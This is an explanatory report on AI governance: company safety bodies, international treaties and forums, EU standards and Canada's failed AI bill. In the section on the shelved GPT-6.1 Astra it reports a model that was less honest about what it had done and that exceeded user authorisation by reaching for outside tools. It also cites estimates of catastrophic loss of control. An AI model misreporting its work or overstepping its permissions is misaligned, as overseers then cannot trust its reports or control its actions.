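If the committee refused to release a model and Altman wanted to go ahead, the committee could rely on a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. If the company released the model anyway, the nonprofit's board could remove the company's directors, and California could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

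The protection has limits. Nothing in the conditions lets an attorney general overrule the committee if it approves a dangerous model. Unlike an institutional review board, the committee has only the mission to guide it, and people disagree about what would benefit all of humanity. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum does not expressly require the state's permission.

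Most of the directors who would enforce the committee's decisions against the company also run it. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. When the attorneys general announced the conditions, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

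Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in a detailed check of OpenAI's compliance and accepts that the committee has used its powers. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed before their release. His description could fit either a week's delay to finish a test or a month's delay over a serious danger.

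The campaigners are not neutral, but their list of what outsiders cannot check is hard to dispute. OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no sign that it has its own staff. If it relies on the company's employees for information, it may learn of a problem only after they decide it is serious. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the campaigners suggest, but it is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the nonprofit is supposed to have final authority.

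OpenAI's older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, makes an internal staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the second framework omits the group's role and largely covers models released outside the company. OpenAI may therefore face no penalty under SB 53 for bypassing the group.

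One criticism weakened on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will observe the company's board without a vote, which appears to satisfy the condition about a second separate director seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and advises the US government's centre for testing AI, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. Few people have the knowledge to sit on such a committee, and the same names come up repeatedly.

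Christiano is unlikely to be a complacent member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not yet meet that standard, but could easily do so by publishing how many releases it has reviewed, delayed and refused each year. OpenAI has meanwhile let in four outside organisations as embedded assessors, which may eventually provide some independent evidence.

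### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number they can elect grows over time to a majority of the board. Their first choices included Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

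The trust chooses the directors who supervise management, but it does not review models. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could warn the directors privately and eventually replace enough of them to change the chief executive. That might take months, whereas OpenAI's committee can block a release on the day it is due. The trust is better placed in a slow dispute about the company's direction, because its members do not sit on the board they appoint and would not have to overrule themselves.

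Shareholders can weaken the trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of them could change its powers without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. This matters more since Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, because some shares now belong to investors who may care only about returns. The listing should also make the trust's rights easier to check, since listed American companies must file their charters publicly. No comparable agreement with a state attorney general protects the trust, because Anthropic was never a charity.

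### Google DeepMind's councils

DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought their company in 2014, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. Somewhat more is known about DeepMind's current councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research projects and products against Google's AI principles, and its chairs have included Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. A separate AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg has led, focuses on extreme risks from very powerful systems.

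Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives such bodies a formal role. It identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, for instance by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. If a model reaches one of these levels, developers must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are adequate. Google commits not to release the model until a corporate governance body, which may be one of the councils, accepts the argument.

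Formally, this is closer to ethics review than anything at Anthropic, because a committee examines a particular model and can refuse it. But senior managers lead the councils, and managers responsible for both the company's products and its safety have reason to find the safeguards adequate. China's compulsory committees have a similar weakness, though they must include people from other organisations. There appears to be no public record of either council refusing a frontier model. The councils may settle problems earlier, or they may approve whatever reaches them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

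### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessor at completing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to exceed what the user had authorised, sometimes by trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. The fullest account is Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. It describes OpenAI's trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and ensuring that it did not give up at the first obstacle.

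The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new products. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the public explanation, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes her. She is an employee, not a member of the Safety and Security Committee. Reporter.gr attributes the decision to "the company", and none of these accounts mentions the committee.

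So it is not known whether the committee ordered the halt, endorsed a decision management had already made, or had no part in it. Jain's role suggests that the process at least started with management. The committee may still have mattered, because safety staff can argue for a delay more confidently if they know an independent body could impose one anyway. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities can also miss faults such as dishonest reports to users, so the committee's power to halt a model that passes those thresholds is useful. The attorneys general could find out what happened by asking at their next quarterly meeting, though they are not obliged to publish the answer.

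### Anthropic's abandoned pledge and its delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

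An earlier promise had also changed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training models that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing detailed warning signs for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its system of levels in October 2024.

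Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February, management and the directors made the decision, and the trustees could comment on it but not block it. The trustees' opinion of the new version does not appear to be public. They could still replace directors afterwards, but would probably not have done so over a change that the whole board supported unless they considered the pledge essential to the company's mission. SB 53 does not stop a developer from rewriting its framework.

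Nine months later the company slowed down anyway, when Amodei announced on 30 November that training of its next model would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security requirements that must be met before training, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. The wait gives staff time to test the model before it can influence the next one.

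Anthropic moved pre-training, the first long stage of building a model, to January, though some headlines described the change as a delay to the release of the next Claude. Stopping before pre-training costs less than shelving a finished model, and reviewers can still affect how developers build the model. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

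These reports attribute the decision to Amodei or to the company, and none mentions the trust. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him rejecting a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but saying that "we would stop" if Anthropic ceased to believe it could build AI safely. On the available evidence, he and his colleagues would judge whether that point had come.

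The delay is a sacrifice for a company that had gone public 11 days earlier, and it is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it no longer meant to restrain itself. But the delay protects the public differently from the earlier promise to pause, which named a condition in advance, so outsiders could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In November management chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, and nobody outside the company is known to have a say in whether training starts in January.

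## How far have treaties, ethics instruments and open forums been joined across borders?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has come closest to combining a treaty, an ethics instrument and an open forum internationally. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence binds any state that ratifies it. The Council also publishes a method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights, and it let civil society and industry observe the treaty negotiations. But only the EU had ratified the treaty by late 2026, so it was not yet in force. The United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO, reach many more countries but cannot compel them to act.

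### A treaty with looser duties for companies

The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Its 46 member states worked on the text for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that join must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and set up effective oversight. They must also seek public discussion and multistakeholder consultation on important questions about AI. Each country reports to a conference of all the parties, which cannot impose fines.

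The treaty's duties are looser for companies not acting for the state. Article 3 requires each country to address the risks these companies create, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures, which its declaration does not list.

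The treaty also excludes national defence, and it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does not cover most training of frontier models. A government could join and still rely largely on developers' voluntary promises if it could argue that those promises addressed the risks.

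### The closed drafting group

Civil society groups wanted stricter rules for companies, but they lost access to the most important negotiations in January 2023, when the negotiating committee moved the drafting into a group open only to prospective parties. The news site Euractiv reported that the US had asked for this to avoid revealing its positions to outsiders. Civil society organisations protested. They could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but only after governments had negotiated the wording. The Council of Europe says that the private sector, civil society and academia "contributed as observers", which is accurate but leaves out this dispute.

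In early 2024 many of the groups published an open letter urging negotiators not to exempt companies or national security. The final text included little of what they wanted. Excluding them from the drafting may not have changed the result, because several governments opposed binding companies directly and could have refused to sign. Open drafting would at least have made those governments defend their position in front of its critics.

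The new committee that looks after the treaty admitted 34 organisations as observers in April 2026, including digital rights groups, a trade union confederation, the International Chamber of Commerce and standards bodies, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Türkiye alone held up an application from the International Network Against Cyber Hate by objecting to it. The committee at first accepted the objection, but the Netherlands had the question reopened the next day, and the committee postponed its decision until June.

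### How the assessment method works

The Council of Europe's assessment method, called HUDERIA, covers some of the same questions as an ethics review. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides it into four elements. A city that wants to use AI to select welfare claims for fraud investigation might apply them as follows:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** Staff describe the system's purpose, its data and the role of human decision-makers, and identify the people it may affect. They look for risk factors in the welfare setting, in the system's design and in the city's plans for using it. Then they map possible harms, such as stopping a disabled claimant's income by mistake, and estimate how probable and severe each one is. Severity covers how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. In a last step, triage, staff use the results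 to decide how thorough the rest of the process should be.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** Staff ask claimants and welfare advisers whether they have understood the harms correctly and whether the planned safeguards would help.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** Staff examine the likely effects on rights in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The city decides how to prevent or reduce the harms and how a claimant can get a wrong decision put right. It repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

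HUDERIA's first element also helps the city decide whether AI is appropriate at all, as an ethics committee might. But the city makes this decision itself, and HUDERIA creates no committee that could refuse the project. HUDERIA has no legal force, and users may reorder its elements or leave some out. A country that joins the treaty may choose another method if that method meets the treaty's requirements on risk.

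The method's official standing is also modest. The Council of Europe's publication states that its Committee of Ministers "approved" the detailed guidance on risk analysis in February 2026, but the decision, in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of it. The guidance on stakeholder engagement was still a draft that April, when committee members asked for more attention to people indirectly affected by a system.

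HUDERIA suits a welfare tool better than a frontier model because its analysis starts from a particular use. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to imagine thousands of uses and might still miss the worst one.

### One ratification out of 21 signatories

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members as signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. China, India and Brazil have not signed.

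The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five, and at least four more are needed. Even if all four arrived before Christmas, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

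Ratifying the treaty was relatively easy for the EU because it already had the AI Act. For the same reason, the treaty changes little for companies there, and it does not bring forward the duties for high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed. The treaty could make more difference in countries with no comprehensive AI law, but they must do more before they can ratify it. Moldova, Canada and Israel told the committee in April that they were trying to speed up ratification, adapt their domestic rules and develop policy tools.

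### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI, and governments and other stakeholders discuss it at the dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI.

Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

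Unlike the EU's scientific panel, the UN panel may include people who work for AI companies. One of its members, Silvio Savarese, is chief scientist at Salesforce. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the UN panel's first report did not establish its independence.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, estimates that the US has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Dozens of governance instruments are already meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, but the panel calls them fragmented and says their real-world effects are rarely measured. Most countries,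 including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It does not recommend a solution, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Their caution probably helped experts from the United States, China and Russia to agree on one broad account of the risks. But a government with no AI specialists learns what the risks are without being told which rule to adopt. Officials also do not have to respond to the panel, whereas the EU's AI Office must decide what to do about a qualified alert.

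### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 member states took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 took part, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The UN's own figure is probably the most reliable. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats it and adds that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 stakeholder organisations attended.

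The result fell short of expectations. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". In April, one of the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the aim was to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

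The main product was a summary by López and her Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on four points: AI brings both promise and risks, countries differ greatly in their capacity to develop and govern it, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute any of these points. States did not negotiate the summary as a binding text, so it does not commit them to anything.

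The consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions in six months. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments have few computers and specialists of their own, so they may fear missing out on AI more than they fear a dangerous model. Future meetings could address both concerns by training evaluators in those countries.

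The General Assembly can recommend AI policies to its members but cannot legislate for them. It gave the panel no right to inspect companies and gave the dialogue no power to impose rules. A binding agreement would need a separate treaty, which each government could decline to join. Ressa told UN News (2026), "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" The next dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a further one.

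### UNESCO's ethics recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is the broadest international ethics instrument on AI, covering data protection, education, the environment and other areas. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Member states are supposed to report what they have done to carry it out, but face no penalty if they do nothing.

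UNESCO offers two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. The ethical impact assessment covers a particular AI system, while the readiness assessment covers a whole country, including its laws, institutions, research, infrastructure and public attitudes. For the readiness assessment, local researchers collect evidence and consult government, companies, universities and civil society, then publish a report with recommendations. The process combines ethics advice with consultation but leaves any legislation to the country's politicians.

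In 2025 UNESCO said that more than 70 countries were working with the readiness assessment. That total included countries that had not yet completed it.

Chile offers the best evidence that a law might follow the assessment. It was the first country to complete the assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The timing suggests that the assessment helped, and UNESCO presents Chile as a success. But members of Congress had already introduced an AI bill in 2023, and the government's bill sorts systems by risk much as the EU AI Act does. Chile might well have pursued a law without the assessment, which may have made its officials better prepared.

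### Duplicated forums and absent states

Governments now have many places to discuss AI. In about six weeks of summer 2026, they could attend the G7 summit, the UN dialogue, two other UN events in Geneva and a world AI conference in Shanghai. Some of these events overlap in name as well as subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva a year earlier, with around 170 countries represented, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered the results as input to the new UN dialogue.

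Many countries are nevertheless absent from most arrangements. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The sample excluded UNESCO's Recommendation, which has much wider support but weaker requirements.

The table also includes the Hiroshima Friends Group, made up of countries that support a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The Friends Group's membership figure comes from CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, and Tanner and colleagues describe the organization China proposed.

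| Forum or instrument | Published count | What joining requires of a country | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding duties, once it has ratified and the treaty is in force | China, India and Brazil, among others |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations in 2026 | Nothing | 30 UN members |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 193 member states in 2021 | Reports on progress | The United States, which was not a member in 2021 |
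| Hiroshima Friends Group | 66 countries and regions | Voluntary support for the code | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | No clear commitments so far | All Western countries |

Duplication is hardest on small governments. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow five processes, while a large technology company can send staff to all of them. Duplication also lets powerful countries choose the forum that suits them. China can promote its own organisation, and the United States can concentrate on Pax Silica, a 24-signatory group that deals mainly with technology supply chains. The United States sent only working-level officials to the UN dialogue and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

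A merged forum that included every country, however, would probably have to settle for what its least willing members could accept. A smaller group can agree on something more precise and let others adopt it later. The G7's reporting framework is a test of whether this approach works.

### How a G7 code spread

In October 2023 G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process that Japan had launched that May. The code lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks, reporting publicly on a system's abilities and protecting it against theft. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to develop a way to monitor whether companies applied the code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains.

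The OECD turned the 11 actions into a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from ten countries. It opened the framework in February 2025, and 25 organisations published reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 May 2026 it launched a second version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The G7's code thus became the basis of a common reporting form for companies in many countries, and the Friends Group extended political support for the code well beyond the G7.

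This is real cooperation between forums, but it mainly spread a way of describing safety practices. A company can fill in the questionnaire without changing its practices, and nobody can fine it for a poor answer. The organisations that have pledged include a preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator, so a longer list does not necessarily mean better coverage of frontier developers. Anthropic, which reported in the first round, was not on the list at the launch.

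Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 digital ministers welcomed the new version. The G7 leaders did not mention the process in their own texts a few weeks later. CAIDP, an American advocacy group in the process's partner community, wants governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. It argues that voluntary commitments cannot provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

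The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in 2023 to cover machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU AI Act and the Framework Convention both use nearly the same wording, so the definition now has legal force in the EU. Governments needed a definition and risked little by sharing one. They would find it much harder to agree on when a developer must not release a model, because a common rule could stop one of their own companies from releasing one.

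## Why do laws, standards and consultations fall out of step?

The EU set a start date for its rules on high-risk AI before anyone had written the technical standards that would help companies follow them. The standards fell behind schedule, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules. Canada's government asked Parliament to pass an AI law before deciding which systems the law would cover, and the bill died after two and a half years. Slow consultation, the order of the steps and the lack of anyone in charge of the whole timetable all contributed to both failures.

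### How European standards bodies reach agreement

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, CENELEC for electrical technology and CEN for most other fields. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial point. This does not require unanimity, but a determined minority can delay a draft for a long time.

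A standard for the AI Act normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission requests the standard. National bodies send experts to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
2. A working group of these experts writes a draft and revises it until it has dealt with the serious objections.
3. In a public enquiry, which usually lasts about three months, each national body collects comments in its own country.
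4. The working group revises the draft again, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The European Commission then checks whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after this last step.

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. They were due by August 2025, according to Euronews, although IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* puts the missed deadline in the autumn. The two bodies now aim to finish by the end of 2026, after which the Commission must still review the texts.

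The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, reported soon after the Act's adoption that experts had struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. Smith, a standards specialist, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. In a later article, Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, concerned the transparency of the process and the mix of experts on the committee.

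CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would publish the standard without a formal vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

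The last measure saves time but weakens consultation. If a patients' group found a mistake during the enquiry, the standard could still be published with the mistake in it, and companies could rely on that version until the next one appeared. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

### How late standards delayed the law

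On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI. It argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that companies lacked standards and guidance, and that some countries had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products. Starting on time, it argued, would therefore raise costs and slow innovation.

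The Commission was itself responsible for some of the missing guidance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that it missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems counted as high-risk, and then a second one, saying it needed more time to consider comments. Chamber of Progress, an American technology trade group quoted by IAPP, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

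The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

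The original plan gave companies a year between the standards and the duties. The new date for hiring and credit systems gives them about eleven months, if the standards appear at the end of 2026. This supports the Commission's claim that it was responding to a real problem. But the Commission's review will use up part of that time, and another delay to the standards would leave companies in the same position as in 2025.

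The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that enough standards or other guidance existed. They would have applied six months after that confirmation for systems in sensitive areas and twelve months after it for regulated products, but no later than the dates now in the law. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules on hiring systems would have applied from September, three months earlier than they will now. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Fixed dates also removed an incentive to delay, because companies whose experts help write the standards could have gained a few months by working slowly.

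### Objections to the delay

In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions urged the Commission to halt its wider digital package, which also covered data protection. In their view, the Commission was presenting a rollback of rights as technical streamlining. The EU's data protection authorities supported some simplification but were concerned about postponing the high-risk rules, and asked legislators to keep any delay short.

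The Commission answered that the changes did not alter which systems the Act covered or what it required of them. This is true of the postponement itself, but another part of the Act gives the delay a lasting effect. A system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to meet the requirements. Now it is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

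The Commission also published no impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the start date, since officials could have compared a six-month delay with a sixteen-month one. They could also have kept the original date for duties that depend little on technical standards, such as a public body's assessment of how a system will affect people's rights.

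The European Commission held three consultations in spring 2025, which drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence that autumn, which drew 513 more. In a separate panel for small businesses, 106 responded. The Commission reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. But the call for evidence closed only five weeks before the proposal appeared, which left little time to change the text in response.

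### A Canadian bill without the details

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two dealt mainly with privacy. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) describes AIDA's goal as a comprehensive framework for regulating AI.

AIDA would have placed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the government never published them. In a 2023 paper explaining the bill, the government said it would need about two years after the bill passed to consult on the first regulations, draft them and bring them into force. Members of Parliament therefore had to judge the bill without knowing which companies it would affect.

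This approach was defensible because ministers can usually amend a regulation faster than Parliament can amend a statute, and the government could not have known in June 2022 that ChatGPT would appear five months later. But the bill's critics could not tell whether it would cover a bank's loan software, a hospital's scheduling tool or both, so they had little to comment on.

McInnes Cooper (2025), a Canadian law firm, reports that the government held no significant consultation with industry or civil society before introducing the bill, and that many saw this as a serious problem. Officials held many meetings afterwards, but by then the government had a text to defend, and people who disagreed with the bill's basic design had to ask Parliament to change it.

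In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. They also added duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill had not addressed. The amendments answered some complaints, but a parliamentary committee had to examine what was in many respects a new bill. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*, criticism continued.

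The committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Parliament was prorogued the same day, which ended every unfinished bill. AIDA therefore died without being voted down, and a well-prepared bill might have died that day too. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that a series of missed opportunities delayed AIDA for so long that it died. This is plausible, because the bill was exposed to a change of prime minister for two and a half years. But a government that consulted first would have introduced its bill later, so it might not have finished sooner.

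### What Canada has done since

Canada has not tried again to pass a general AI law. Its national strategy, *AI for All*, appeared in June 2026, about six months after the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had first promised it. Geist (2026) reports in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government plans no AI-specific regulation and will rely on privacy and online safety laws. Solomon had said that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. Mondaq considers the government unlikely to revive AIDA under this strategy.

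Consultation again drew complaints. Critics said the group advising the government leaned too heavily towards industry, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*.

Several narrower bills were before Parliament by mid-June, covering social media and AI chatbots, deepfakes in elections, and privacy (The Logic, 2026). According to AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*, the privacy bill, C-36, would regulate automated decisions and carries forward the privacy reforms in the old Bill C-27 without AIDA. A dispute about AI models therefore need not hold up privacy reform, which the government first attempted in 2020.

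Bill C-36 would also create a digital regulator that could issue binding orders and impose fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue. Solomon has spoken of "billions of dollars in fines", as quoted in BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. Only a company with more than C$33 billion in global revenue could face a single fine of C$1 billion. The bill had not become law when he said this in September.

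None of these bills would require a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. Solomon has looked abroad for such testing, and in September he discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers. The board would test models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, but no government had launched one.

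Meanwhile, provinces and public bodies have acted within their own fields. In 2024, Ontario took six months to pass a law on AI in its public sector. Federal departments have followed a directive on automated decisions since 2019. The Schwartz Reisman Institute argues that such measures matter more while there is no federal statute. However, the Ontario law and the directive apply to governments, not to the companies that train models.

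### Rule-making and model releases compared

| Process | Start | Finish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's Bill 194, on AI in the public sector | May 2024 | Became law in November 2024 | Six months |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | In force on 27 July 2026 | Just over eight months |
| EU Code of Practice | Opening meeting, 30 September 2024 | Final text, 10 July 2025 | Just over nine months |
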